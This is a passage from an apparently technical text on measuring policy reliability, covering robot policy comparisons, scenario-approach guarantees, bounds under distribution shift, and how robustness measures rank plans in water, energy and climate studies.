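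### Comparing two policies

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two learned policies on a two-armed robot that had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. They ran each policy twice from each of ten starting arrangements, and the person scoring the runs didn't know which policy was in control. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs (Wilson interval 43% to 82%) and policy B in 14 of 20 (48% to 85%). Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that they cannot call either policy better.

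Distinguishing two such policies takes far more runs than most robot laboratories can carry out. *Physical AI* puts the number needed to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% at about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. By the same formula, distinguishing 65% from 70% takes about 1,380 trials per policy.

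Percentages without counts hide this problem. In a pancake-flipping task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded 15 successes in 18 runs for one policy and 11 in 17 for another. Assuming at the start that every success rate was equally likely, they estimated an 11% chance that the lower-scoring policy was actually better. When they repeated the calculation with ten times as many successes and failures, the percentages were the same but the difference was clear.

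The two tray policies started from the same arrangements, so their results can also be compared in pairs. Kress-Gazit and colleagues list the failures by arrangement, which gives these counts:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 10 | 3 |
| A fails | 4 | 3 |

The 13 pairs in which both policies succeeded or both failed don't help to rank them. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs with different results. If the policies are equally good, each of those pairs is like a fair coin toss. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares robot policies from matched starting conditions, gives the exact p-value as

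p = 2 Σᵢ C(b+c, i) (1/2)^(b+c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where b and c are the numbers of pairs that each policy won. With four pairs for B and three for A, p equals 1, because seven tosses cannot split more evenly than 4 to 3. Pairing doesn't rescue this comparison, but it would make a larger test cheaper. If the policies kept disagreeing in 35% of pairs, about 1,090 pairs would be enough to detect the 5-point difference, instead of 1,380 separate trials for each policy.

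Pairing helps more when two policies tend to fail in the same scenarios, because the shared failures cancel out. In the reservoir example, A alone passes in 16% of scenarios and B alone in 10.5%. Detecting the 5.5-point difference takes about 1,100 scenarios per policy with separate draws, but only about 680 if both policies are tested on the same ones. If A passed wherever B did and in another 5.5% of scenarios, about 150 shared scenarios would be enough. In a simulator, pairing takes no extra work because the analyst can replay each scenario exactly. On real robots, someone has to restore the scene by hand, but needing fewer trials can justify the effort. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that 57 matched pairs can separate two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points.

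McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful for the tray experiment. Ten of the 13 failures came from arrangements on which the policy failed both runs, so twenty runs on ten arrangements contain less information than twenty runs on twenty arrangements. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) warns that repeated runs on one task can invalidate the test's error rate, although the difference in success rates, (b−c)/n for n pairs, is still correct. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) therefore treats each scene as a unit. The experimenters ran three pairs of trials per scene, then drew whole scenes with replacement 20,000 times to see how much the result varied. Similarly, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects, however many times the robot handles each one.

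A close result also tempts researchers to run a few more trials and test again, which raises the chance of a false finding. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test that allows repeated checks while limiting that chance. After each pair of trials, the evaluator either declares a winner or continues, up to a maximum set in advance. The test divides a fixed allowable chance of error among the possible stopping points, which determines how strong the evidence must be to stop at each one. In their experiments, it needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. If the two policies are nearly equal, it usually reaches the maximum without a verdict. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial-progress scores, which provide more information per trial than pass-or-fail results.

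### Two levels of chance

Many simulators include randomness within each scenario. For example, two flights in the same average wind can end differently because the gusts differ. Each scenario then has its own success probability, so "pass rate" can mean two things.

Suppose a policy succeeds in every episode in half of the scenarios and in 80% of episodes in the other half. Its success rate over all episodes is 90%. But if the requirement is a success rate of at least 95% within a scenario, the policy meets it in only 50% of scenarios. A delivery company that flies in different weather every day would care mostly about the 90%. A factory that installs one robot in one building would care more about the 50%, because its conditions stay much the same after installation.

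Running one episode per scenario cannot distinguish this policy from one that succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario. Both succeed in nine episodes out of ten on average, with the same random variation, but the second policy does not reach 95% reliability in any scenario. To tell them apart, the analyst has to draw a set of scenarios and run several episodes in each, which is called nested sampling.

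With a fixed budget of 1,000 episodes, nested sampling estimates the overall success rate less precisely but lets the analyst estimate how reliability varies between scenarios. Running each episode in a different scenario estimates the 90% rate with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Running 20 episodes in each of 50 scenarios gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, roughly the same as 320 independent episodes. The estimate of variation also has error, because a scenario with 80% reliability has about a 7% chance of producing at least 19 successes in 20. An analyst who counts every scenario with 19 or 20 successes as reliable would report, on average, that 53.5% of scenarios are reliable when the true share is 50%. Running more episodes per scenario would reduce this bias, but adding scenarios would not.

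Schnitzer, Abate and Parker handle both levels at once in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024). In one example, a simulated drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in weather that differs between environments. They trained the policy on 300 sampled environments and verified it on another 300. For each verification environment, they used up to a million simulated flights to calculate a lower limit on the policy's chance of success. The lowest of these limits was 71%.

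Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem implies, with 99% confidence, that the drone's success probability falls below 71% in at most 2.7% of new environments. In a sample of 1,000 new environments, it fell below 71% in 0.3%. If they had known every success probability exactly, the rule for clean runs would have given a limit of 1.5% instead of 2.7%. The limit is higher because some of their lower limits on the success probabilities may be wrong. They can also guarantee a higher success probability by ignoring the worst few verification environments, but this increases the risk that a new environment falls below it. Ignoring five raises the limit on that risk from 2.7% to 5.2%.

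### Policies tuned on the test scenarios

Suppose a developer trains 20 policies whose true pass rates are all 70%, tests each in 100 separately drawn scenarios and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 78% or 79%. The excess over 70% is due to luck, so the policy will probably score lower in new scenarios.

One remedy is to test the winning policy again in fresh scenarios. Another is to set a stricter standard from the start. For a guarantee that holds whichever of the 20 policies wins, the developer must allow each policy a twentieth of the total error probability, which at 95% confidence is 0.25% instead of 5%. With a 1% failure limit, the number of runs each policy must complete without a failure then rises from 299 to 597.

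Tuning a continuous setting means choosing among infinitely many policies, so nobody can divide the error that way. The scenario approach, a body of theory control engineers have developed since the mid-2000s, offers a different correction. Its main appeal, as Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) explain in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, is that a designer can certify a design with the same data used to make it. In the basic version, the designer draws N scenarios and picks the design with the best objective value among those that meet the requirements in every scenario.

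A dike with an adjustable height is a simple case. If the engineer makes it just high enough for the worst of N sampled floods, it passes in all N scenarios. The next flood is equally likely to rank anywhere among the N+1 floods, so the probability that it exceeds all the earlier ones and overtops the dike is 1/(N+1).

For designs with d adjustable parameters, Sessa, Frick and colleagues (2018), in *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning*, give the general result. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, the chance that the chosen design has a failure probability above ε is at most

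Σᵢ C(N,i) εⁱ(1−ε)^(N−i), for i from 0 to d−1

With one parameter, this equals (1−ε)^N, so 299 scenarios again give a 1% limit at 95% confidence. With ten parameters, the designer needs about 1,570 for the same limit. The expression is the same as the one for a fresh test with d−1 failures, so a ten-parameter design that passes every tuning scenario gets the same guarantee as a design that fails nine scenarios in a fresh test of the same size.

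Sessa and colleagues wanted to plan routes for self-driving cars, where choices such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right make the problem non-convex. They restricted the form of the policy and derived a larger sample size to account for these choices. For a 1% failure limit, their formula adds about 158 scenarios for each continuous parameter and about 110 for each yes-or-no variable.

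This kind of guarantee is impractical for neural networks. Training one isn't a convex problem, so the formula doesn't apply. Even if it did, it would require over 600,000 scenarios for the policies that GS and colleagues tested, which have two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping separate environments for verification, which works for any policy, however it was produced.

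Carè and colleagues base their correction on a design's complexity, which is the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have led to the same design, rather than on its number of parameters. If a design meets its requirements in all 1,000 scenarios used to create it and has a complexity of ten, their formula limits its failure probability to about 2.2% at 95% confidence. The limit would be about 0.3% for a design that passed in 1,000 scenarios that were not used to create it.

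Their new result covers requirements that the designer adds later. For example, an engineer might design a controller to be stable and then want to know how often it is stable with a given safety margin. To limit the probability of failing the new requirement, the engineer adds the number of scenarios that fail it to the original complexity. If 20 of the 1,000 scenarios fail, the total is at most 30, and the limit is about 4.9%. A fresh test with 20 failures in 1,000 runs would give a limit of 2.9%, but it would require another 1,000 runs.

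The correction works only if the design procedure is consistent, meaning that adding a scenario changes the design if and only if the current design fails that scenario. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't meet this condition, because even a successful extra episode usually changes the network's weights.

### When the conditions of use differ

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also tested a policy for folding shirts, which succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After their laboratory was reorganised, they ran the policy eight more times from the same arrangements, and it failed every time. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the change, because even at a success rate of 43%, the lower end of the Wilson interval for the first 20 runs, eight failures in a row have a probability of only about 1%. More runs before the reorganisation would have narrowed the interval but would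 not have made it a better guide to the policy's performance afterwards.

The scenario approach has the same limitation. Its guarantees rest on independent draws from a single distribution, as *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for the method, states explicitly. The review *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that the approach makes no assumption about the underlying distribution, so the analyst doesn't have to know it, but future scenarios have to come from the same distribution.

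If the distribution does change, a limit on the size of the change also limits the loss in pass rate. The change can be measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. "The policy meets all its requirements" is one such event, so if the distance is at most τ, the pass rate can fall by at most τ. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a study of how people adapt their behaviour to automated classifiers, proves the same limit for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1.

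Another measure is the density ratio, which is how likely a scenario is in use divided by how likely it was in the test. If this ratio is at most κ for every scenario, then the total probability of the failing scenarios, which is the failure probability, is at most κ times as high in use as in the test.

| Limit on the change | Lowest possible pass rate, from 0.95 | Lowest possible pass rate, from 0.999 |
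|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.949 |
| τ = 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.899 |
| κ = 2 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| κ = 3 | 0.85 | 0.997 |

For a policy that rarely fails, the density ratio gives a much better guarantee, because doubling a small failure probability still leaves it small. However, it gives no guarantee if the policy can face conditions that the test could never have produced. Suppose 95% of future conditions follow the test distribution and 5% are entirely new. No finite κ covers the new conditions, but the total variation distance is at most 0.05, so a pass rate of 0.95 cannot fall below 0.90.

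Sampling error adds to these limits. If a policy passes in 950 of 1,000 scenarios, the lower end of its Wilson interval is 93.5%. With τ = 0.10, the change in distribution could lower the pass rate by another ten points, so the analyst can defend only 83.5% in use. Running more scenarios could recover most of the 1.5 points lost to sampling but none of those ten.

Rankings are even more sensitive than single scores. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a learning system with memory, proves that the difference between two options can change by up to twice the total variation distance when the largest possible loss is 1. In the reservoir example, A leads B by 5.5 points. If 2.75% of the probability moves from scenarios where only A passes to scenarios where only B passes, the lead disappears.

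Justifying a value for τ or κ is the hard part in practice. An analyst can compare past and recent records, but rare conditions leave few records, and a future change may not resemble earlier ones. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) illustrates the risk with a method that lets a robot decline to act when its options look unsafe. Its developers calibrated the method to keep violations below 5%. The median violation rate stayed under that limit when they changed the objects or the set of tasks, but rose to 8.7% when the noise went well beyond the calibrated range. They recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range of noise than users expect.

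Small changes in probability can also compound during a run. Suppose a change in climate makes each month's possible river flows at most 1.02 times as likely as in the test, whatever happened in earlier months. Over the 156 months of the Lake Powell study, the ratio for a whole sequence of flows could reach 1.02^156, or about 22. This limit would then not rule out a rise in the failure probability from 5% to 100%.

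Limits on the average return have the same problem. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) considers a change of at most ε_P, in total variation, to the probabilities of what happens at each step. The average return can then change by up to 2γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between zero and R_max, the return can never exceed 100 R_max. The formula passes that value once ε_P reaches about 0.5%, so for larger changes the guarantee doesn't exclude any outcome.

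### Certificates for learned policies

Researchers have combined these results into certificates for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The certificates look similar but apply to different quantities. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), which is included in the table, certifies a policy before anyone runs it.

| Certificate | Quantity it limits | Distribution it covers |
|---|---|---|
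| Cloete and colleagues | Probability that an episode violates the requirement | Episodes with the same starting states and dynamics as in the original tests |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Share of environments where the success probability is below a stated level | New environments from the distribution that produced the verification set |
| GS and colleagues, reliability | Probability that an episode fails any requirement | Episodes at each tested noise setting |
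| GS and colleagues, performance | Average reward | Episodes at each tested noise setting |

None of these certificates limits the worst case. In the drone example, the success probability could be zero in the 2.7% of environments that the guarantee does not cover. The overall success rate would still be at least 0.973 × 0.71, or about 69%.

Cloete and colleagues start with a cautious policy and adapt it to work faster. In their experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazardous area. From about 10,000 episodes, they calculated with 99.99999% confidence that the cautious policy's failure probability was at most 0.9%. They then limited the adapted policy's probability density for any action to at most α times the cautious policy's. Since this factor can multiply at every step, the adapted policy's failure probability over T steps is at most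 0.009 × α^T.

With 21 steps, the limit reaches about 10% at α = 1.12 and 100% at about α = 1.25. The policies were much safer when Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes at settings in this range, and the results supported a limit of about 2.5%. The advance guarantee also allowed little improvement, since at α = 1.12 the adapted policy finished only 2.1% sooner. To keep the number of steps low, Cloete and colleagues had already made the vehicle choose its actions a tenth as often as usual. The method therefore suits short tasks in which even a first trial could be dangerous, because a direct test gives a far more useful number wherever testing is safe.

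GS and colleagues test policies directly. They consider a buyer, such as a telecoms operator, who can send observations to a supplier's policy and see its actions but cannot inspect how it works. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses the goal or exceeds a safety budget. They run 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting, and certify a policy if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure probability is at most 5%.

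Combining the two requirements changed the verdicts. In a simulation of a walking "ant" robot, one policy failed the task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. In a navigation task, the same training method produced a policy that always reached the goal but exceeded the budget in 12.3% of episodes. A policy trained with an explicit safety constraint failed one or both requirements in 2.9% of navigation episodes. The upper limit on its failure rate was 3.3%, low enough for a certificate. GS and colleagues trained one policy per method and task, from a single random seed, so each certificate applies to that policy and not to the training method.

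Their certificate for the average reward is much less informative. In the navigation task, the certified policy earned 21.7 points on average, but the guaranteed average was −278.3. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts an amount proportional to the range of possible rewards, and a deduction of 300 points implies that GS and colleagues assumed a range of about 20,000 points. At one point they describe the guaranteed average as the minimum reward the policy would receive, but a single episode can score lower.

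GS and colleagues certify several noise settings together using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the settings. With nine settings and 90% overall confidence, each is allowed an error of about 1.1%. The guarantee holds for all nine settings at once but doesn't cover the settings between them. In the navigation task, the certified policy stayed certified under random noise in its actions. But adding the lowest nonzero level of observation noise they tested raised its failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9%. The policy stops meeting the 5% limit somewhere between zero and that level, and finding where would take tests with less noise.

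## What planning studies found when they compared it with other measures

Planning researchers have tested how much the choice of robustness measure matters in practice by scoring the same policies with several measures, mostly in models of water systems. Some pairs of measures produced almost identical rankings of the policies, while others produced nearly opposite ones. Two of the main studies did not include the pass rate, so some of the evidence about it is indirect.

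### Four water utilities in North Carolina

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) studied four water utilities in North Carolina's Research Triangle, where water is becoming scarce. The utilities can transfer water to one another. A plan sets the risk of shortage at which each utility restricts its customers' water use and the risk at which it requests a transfer. Restrictions reduce revenue, so the plan also sets how much each utility saves and how much it spends on insurance.

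The utilities had three requirements, for reliability, drought restrictions and worst-case cost. Reed and Herman report that no plan met all three without both transfers and financial tools.

Herman and colleagues then asked which plan each of four robustness measures would select. One was the share of scenarios in which a plan met all three requirements, and another was a satisficing measure of the info-gap type. The other two measured regret. One compared a plan's results in each scenario with the best available in that scenario. *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* describes the other as a comparison with the plan's own results in the best-estimate scenario.

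The measures led to substantially different plans, although the two regret measures tended to agree. Only the plan with the highest joint pass rate met all three requirements. The joint pass rate had an advantage because it counts exactly those requirements, while regret measures how close a plan stays to a benchmark. The result still matters to the utilities, because choosing by regret would have given them a plan that didn't meet all their own requirements.

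Herman and colleagues therefore recommend a satisficing measure based on several requirements that analysts have carefully worked out with the people affected. This argument depends on how well the thresholds reflect what those people want. If the utilities would accept 98.9% reliability in return for a large saving, a pass rate with a 99% threshold will favor a plan they like less.

Other choices in the analysis also affected which plan ranked highest. Searching for plans by computer produced more robust ones than scoring a list drawn up in advance, which tends to stay close to current practice. Growth in demand affected success more than river flows did, so a study that varied only the climate would have missed the main threat.

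### How often two measures agree

McPhail and colleagues use their three steps (transforming the results, selecting scenarios and condensing the results into one number) to predict when two measures will agree. They expect more agreement when the two measures use similar steps and when one policy consistently outperforms another across scenarios. They tested these predictions on three systems.

| System | Options | Scenarios | Results scored |
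|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Adelaide, Australia | 72 plans for new water supplies | 125 | Share of years in which supply meets demand |
| Lake Como, Italy | 19 rules for releasing water | 28 | Share of days without flooding; average share of irrigation demand met |
| The Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta | 11 sequences of flood-protection measures | 3,000 | Flood damage; casualties |

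For each pair of measures, McPhail and colleagues calculated the share of option pairs that both measures ranked in the same order. There were 2,556 option pairs for Adelaide, 171 for Lake Como and 55 for the Waas. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half of the pairs.

Their classification includes the pass rate, under the name Starr's domain criterion, but this comparison omits it and covers ten other measures. Five of the 45 possible pairings illustrate the range of results.

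| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best case and worst case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and undesirable deviations | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |
| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

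The last step, condensing the results into one number, had the most influence. Measures that use an average, a sum or a single value mostly agreed with one another. Peakedness, which compares the spread of the middle 80% of results with the spread of the middle half, agreed with almost none of the others because it describes the shape of a policy's results and ignores their level. If one policy beats another by the same amount in every scenario, the two have equal peakedness, which is an exception to McPhail and colleagues' claim that all measures agree when one option is better in every scenario.

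Some of the low figures come from ties. In Adelaide, many plans have zero reliability in their worst scenario, so the worst-case measure ranks them as equal. McPhail and colleagues count two measures as agreeing on a tie only if both produce it, so 41% agreement between the worst case and the average doesn't mean that they rank the other 59% of pairs in opposite orders.

The 11% for irrigation at Lake Como is harder to dismiss. Undesirable deviations measure how far a policy's worse results fall below its own median. A rule that delivers little water in every scenario can therefore score better than one that usually delivers plenty but sometimes falls short. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the climate projections. In all of them, less snowmelt fills the lake for summer, but the timing varies and affects some rules more than others.

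Their framework suggests that the pass rate should often agree with the plain average, since the two differ only in the first step, where the pass rate converts results into passes and failures. For the city's four projects, however, the two measures give the same ranking for only three of the six pairs, because the canal's large surpluses raise its average but not its pass rate.

The agreement would also depend on the threshold. With 28 scenarios, a pass rate can take only 29 values, so some of the 19 rules for Lake Como could easily tie. If the threshold were so strict that no rule met it in any scenario, all 19 would tie at zero. A single agreement figure for the pass rate would therefore mean little unless the threshold were also given.

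Changing the requirement can change how policies rank, even when the measure and the scenarios stay the same. In the Bureau of Reclamation's recent results for seven Colorado River policies, 17 of the 21 pairs of policies rank in the same order for Lake Powell as for Lake Mead. All four exceptions involve the Supply Driven policy with pro rata shortages, which ranks first for Lake Mead but ties for fourth for Lake Powell.

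### The pass rate and info-gap in Sussex

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, compared the pass rate with info-gap robustness. They modelled the Sussex North supply zone in South East England over 50 years. A plan could include any of nine new water sources, from a £3.2 million scheme for refilling an existing reservoir in winter to a new £47.8 million reservoir, and each could start in any of five decades. They combined 72 river flow sequences with four demand projections to produce 288 scenarios.

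There was one requirement, based on past experience. Roach and colleagues defined the risk of a deficit as the share of days with a deficit multiplied by the total volume of the deficits, in megalitres. When they ran the existing system with the previous 50 years of flows, it had 20 deficit days out of 18,263 and a total deficit of 388 megalitres, so its risk was

(20 / 18,263) × 388 = 0.425

They reasoned that customers had found this acceptable, so a plan passed in a scenario if its risk was no higher.

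For the pass rate, Roach and colleagues used a search algorithm to find plans that passed in as many of the 288 scenarios as possible at the lowest cost. For info-gap, they ranked the flow sequences and demand projections by severity, started from the median of each, and moved outwards to neighbouring scenarios for as long as the plan kept passing. The plan's score was the share of the 288 scenarios it passed before it had failed on every route outwards.

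The info-gap plans were more expensive at every level of robustness. Raising the score from 0% to 2% cost over £60 million, because the requirements were hard to meet in several of the scenarios next to the starting point. Among plans that scored above 60%, the info-gap plans regularly included building the £47.8 million reservoir at the start. Plans chosen by pass rate tended to start with a £36.7 million scheme for reusing treated wastewater and add one or two sources, costing about £11 million each, in later decades.

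Roach and colleagues attribute the difference to a "blocking" effect. Suppose one scenario has a moderate drought early in the 50 years and its neighbour has a worse one later. A plan that adds water gradually may fail in the first scenario and pass in the second, although the second ranks as more severe. The info-gap search stops at the first scenario and may never reach the second, which still counts toward the pass rate.

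Because of how the two measures are defined, info-gap could not have led to a cheaper plan than the pass rate in a complete search of the possible plans. The info-gap score counts only the passing scenarios that the info-gap search can reach, while the pass rate counts all of them, so a plan's info-gap score can't exceed its pass rate. A plan with an info-gap score of 80% therefore has a pass rate of at least 80%, and the cheapest plan with a pass rate of at least 80% costs the same or less. The more expensive info-gap plan may pass in more scenarios, so its higher cost doesn't make info-gap the worse method.

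The two searches also differed in thoroughness. The algorithm used for the pass rate improved a population of 200 plans over 500 generations, while the info-gap analysis used 28,000 randomly generated plans. Roach and colleagues found that the difference mattered less than they had expected, perhaps because there were only nine sources to choose from.

Roach and colleagues also tested whether starting from milder or more severe scenarios changed the results. It made little difference to plans with high scores, because a plan that meets the requirements across a wide region meets them around all three starting points. The choice mattered more below 50% robustness, where the milder starting point led to cheaper plans. They caution that the starting point could matter more in a more complex system.

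### Designing policies for a particular measure

An analyst can also use a robustness measure to design policies, by searching for ones that score well on it. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, did this with five measures and a model of the European Union's electricity system. They used 500 scenarios that varied 46 uncertain factors, such as economic growth and the lifetimes of power plants.

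The EU's emissions trading scheme often missed its targets in this model, so the policies could add subsidies for renewables and two kinds of compulsory closure for older or fossil-fuelled plants. Eight settings determined when these actions started and how strong they were. A search algorithm adjusted the settings to reduce costs, raise the share of renewables and cut emissions.

Kwakkel and colleagues left out the pass rate because its threshold would add another uncertain choice, and regret because it is hard to calculate efficiently during a search. Of the five measures they used, one considered only the worst case. Another combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ in a single score, which for results that should be high was

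(μ + 1) / (σ + 1)

In the other three, the mean was one goal and the spread or shape of the results was the second, measured by undesirable deviations, skewness and peakedness.

The worst-case measure produced policies that performed poorly in most scenarios. The combined score produced a single policy that matched or beat all the others on all three results, and the policies based on the mean and peakedness came close to it. In Adelaide, where McPhail and colleagues used peakedness alone, it had ranked options almost in reverse. In this study, including the mean as a separate goal kept the search away from policies with consistently bad results.

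The combined score did well in this case, but it can fall when a policy's results improve, which can't happen with a pass rate that uses a fixed threshold. For example, a policy that scores 1 in both of two scenarios has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its combined score is 2. If its result in the second scenario rises to 3, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 1, and the combined score falls to 1.5.

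The same type of score gave different results in another system. In an earlier conference abstract, *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2015) applied several measures to flood protection on a fictitious Dutch river over 100 years. Their initial results suggested that the combined score led to very cautious plans. Regret measures made the plans easier to compare but gave less information about average performance.

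Both studies recommend using several measures. The electricity study ran its search only once for each measure, and the algorithm relies partly on chance, so some differences between the resulting policies may be random. But nearly all of the policies, whichever measure had guided the search, closed additional fossil-fuelled plants aggressively as soon as renewables fell even slightly behind.

### A climate study that chose regret

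*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compared climate policies by regret instead of a pass rate. It used integrated assessment models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage that the cuts prevent. The 100 models came from combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale CO2 removal becomes possible and five estimates of economic damage.

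For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models, measured each path's regret in welfare, and selected the path with the smallest maximum regret.

They chose this criterion partly because it needs no probabilities for the models. The usual alternative gives every model equal weight, which they doubt is always justified. Regret also takes into account what happens if a government bases its policy on the wrong model, and economists have often used it for climate questions.

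McPhail and colleagues' advice on choosing a measure supports the decision. They recommend measures based on actual performance or regret when the aim is to get the best result rather than to meet a hard constraint. Weighing the costs and benefits of emissions cuts is such a problem. Rennels and colleagues could have required warming to stay within a limit, but a pass rate based on that limit alone would have ignored the cost of the cuts.

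The selected policy reaches net-zero CO2 emissions by 2050, while about 80% of the candidates do so later. Under this policy, warming peaks at an average of 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels across the models, with a range of 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policies and models, the average is 2.6°C and the range extends to 5°C.

The result is so strict because cutting emissions too little can lead to far more regret than cutting them too much. When a policy emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path, the average regret is about four times as high as when it emits that much less, and the maximum regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of the highest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth. Only one of the five damage estimates includes this effect, so the recommendation probably depends heavily on including that estimate.

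This use of regret avoids the problem in the city's example, where adding the canal changed how the other projects ranked. Regret here is measured against the best possible path for each model, so adding a candidate policy doesn't change the regrets of the others. Adding another model could still change the ranking.

Rennels and colleagues checked their result by minimising the average regret instead of the largest. Under that policy, net emissions also reach zero in 2050, but net removal of CO2 starts several decades later. They also calculated a policy that maximises average welfare with the models weighted equally, under which net emissions reach zero nearly 30 years after 2050. They attribute the faster cuts to avoiding regret instead of maximising expected welfare.

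This explanation cannot account for the gap between the two policies based on averages. If W(x, s) is the welfare from policy x in model s and W*(s) is the highest welfare possible in that model, then

average regret of x = average of W*(s) − average of W(x, s)

The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare. The two policies can differ because Rennels and colleagues picked one from the 100 candidates and optimised the other separately. If both faced the same limits on emissions cuts, the slower policy's average regret should be at least as low as the faster one's. The gap of nearly 30 years must therefore come from the list of candidates, the limits or the calculations. Minimising the largest regret is a different criterion from maximising average welfare, so this argument doesn't affect the main result.

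### Testing the measures themselves

To judge which measure selects better policies in a simulation, a researcher has to choose a way of scoring those policies across scenarios, and that choice can favor one of the measures. Herman and colleagues judged plans by the utilities' requirements, which favored the pass rate. Kwakkel and colleagues compared results across all 500 scenarios, which put the worst-case measure at a disadvantage, whereas comparing only the worst scenarios would have favored it.

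The outcomes of real projects would provide an independent standard, but they take decades to observe. Researchers could instead select policies using only the data available in, say, 1980, and simulate them with the river flows recorded since then. This would test the policies against conditions nobody chose, but one river's history is a single scenario, so a policy could do well in it by luck.

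Planners can easily check whether their own decision depends on the measure, because once they have simulated every policy in every scenario, calculating a second or third measure takes almost no extra work. If the measures favor different policies, planners have to decide whether they care most about meeting the requirements, avoiding the worst case or staying close to the best available result. If the measures agree, planners don't have to make that choice, but they still can't be sure that the policy will work. All the measures use the same simulations, so a danger missing from the scenarios affects none of the scores.

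## How the choice of scenarios changes the result

In the earlier reservoir example, drought severity x and flood severity y were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Policy A, which passes if x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.9, scored 72%, and policy B, which passes if x ≤ 0.95 and y ≤ 0.7, scored 66.5%. Both scores can change greatly if the scenarios are chosen differently.

| Scenarios | Policy A | Policy B |
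|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 66.5% |
| Severe droughts likelier (density 2x) | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Droughts from 0 to 1.6 | 45% | 41.6% |
| Droughts from 0.5 to 1 | 54% | 63% |
| Flood severity always 0.5 | 80% | 95% |
| Flood severity always equal to x | 80% | 70% |
| Flood severity always equal to 1 − x | 70% | 65% |

With a density of 2x, the chance of a drought no worse than c is c² instead of c. A scores 0.8² × 0.9 = 0.576 and B scores 0.95² × 0.7 ≈ 0.632. B overtakes A because it tolerates more severe droughts, which now have more weight.

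Extending the drought range to 1.6, with uniform sampling, divides both scores by 1.6, because neither policy passes anywhere in the added range. The ranking stays the same. But someone who compared A's new score of 45% with another reservoir's 60%, measured only on droughts up to 1, could easily conclude that A was less reliable.

### Factors and ranges

If flood severity stays at 0.5, neither policy fails on floods, and B meets all requirements in 95% of scenarios, compared with 80% for A. If drought severity stays at 0.5 and only floods vary, A meets them in 90% of scenarios and B in 70%. Which severity an analyst treats as certain therefore largely determines which policy scores higher.

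Adding a factor can also reveal differences between the people a policy serves. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (Reed, 2020) describes work by Hadjimichael and colleagues on the Upper Colorado River, where earlier analysis had varied only the climate. They also varied water demand, and modelled individual users instead of whole sectors. Neighbouring farmers with similar water rights sometimes faced very different threats. A requirement on the average shortage across all farms could therefore hold while some of those farmers had severe shortages.

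The lower end of a range matters as much as the upper end. Leaving out mild droughts removes scenarios in which A does well, and B scores higher than A once the lower limit rises above 0.275. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar reversal in airport planning, from a 2012 study by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau. A fixed plan did better when future demand varied over a narrow range, and an adaptive plan did better over a wide one. An analyst who tests only conditions close to the forecast will tend to undervalue flexibility, which is most useful when the forecast is badly wrong.

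### Correlations

Analysts often draw each factor's value independently because they have no agreed way to link the factors. This produces some combinations that would rarely occur in reality and too few of the common ones.

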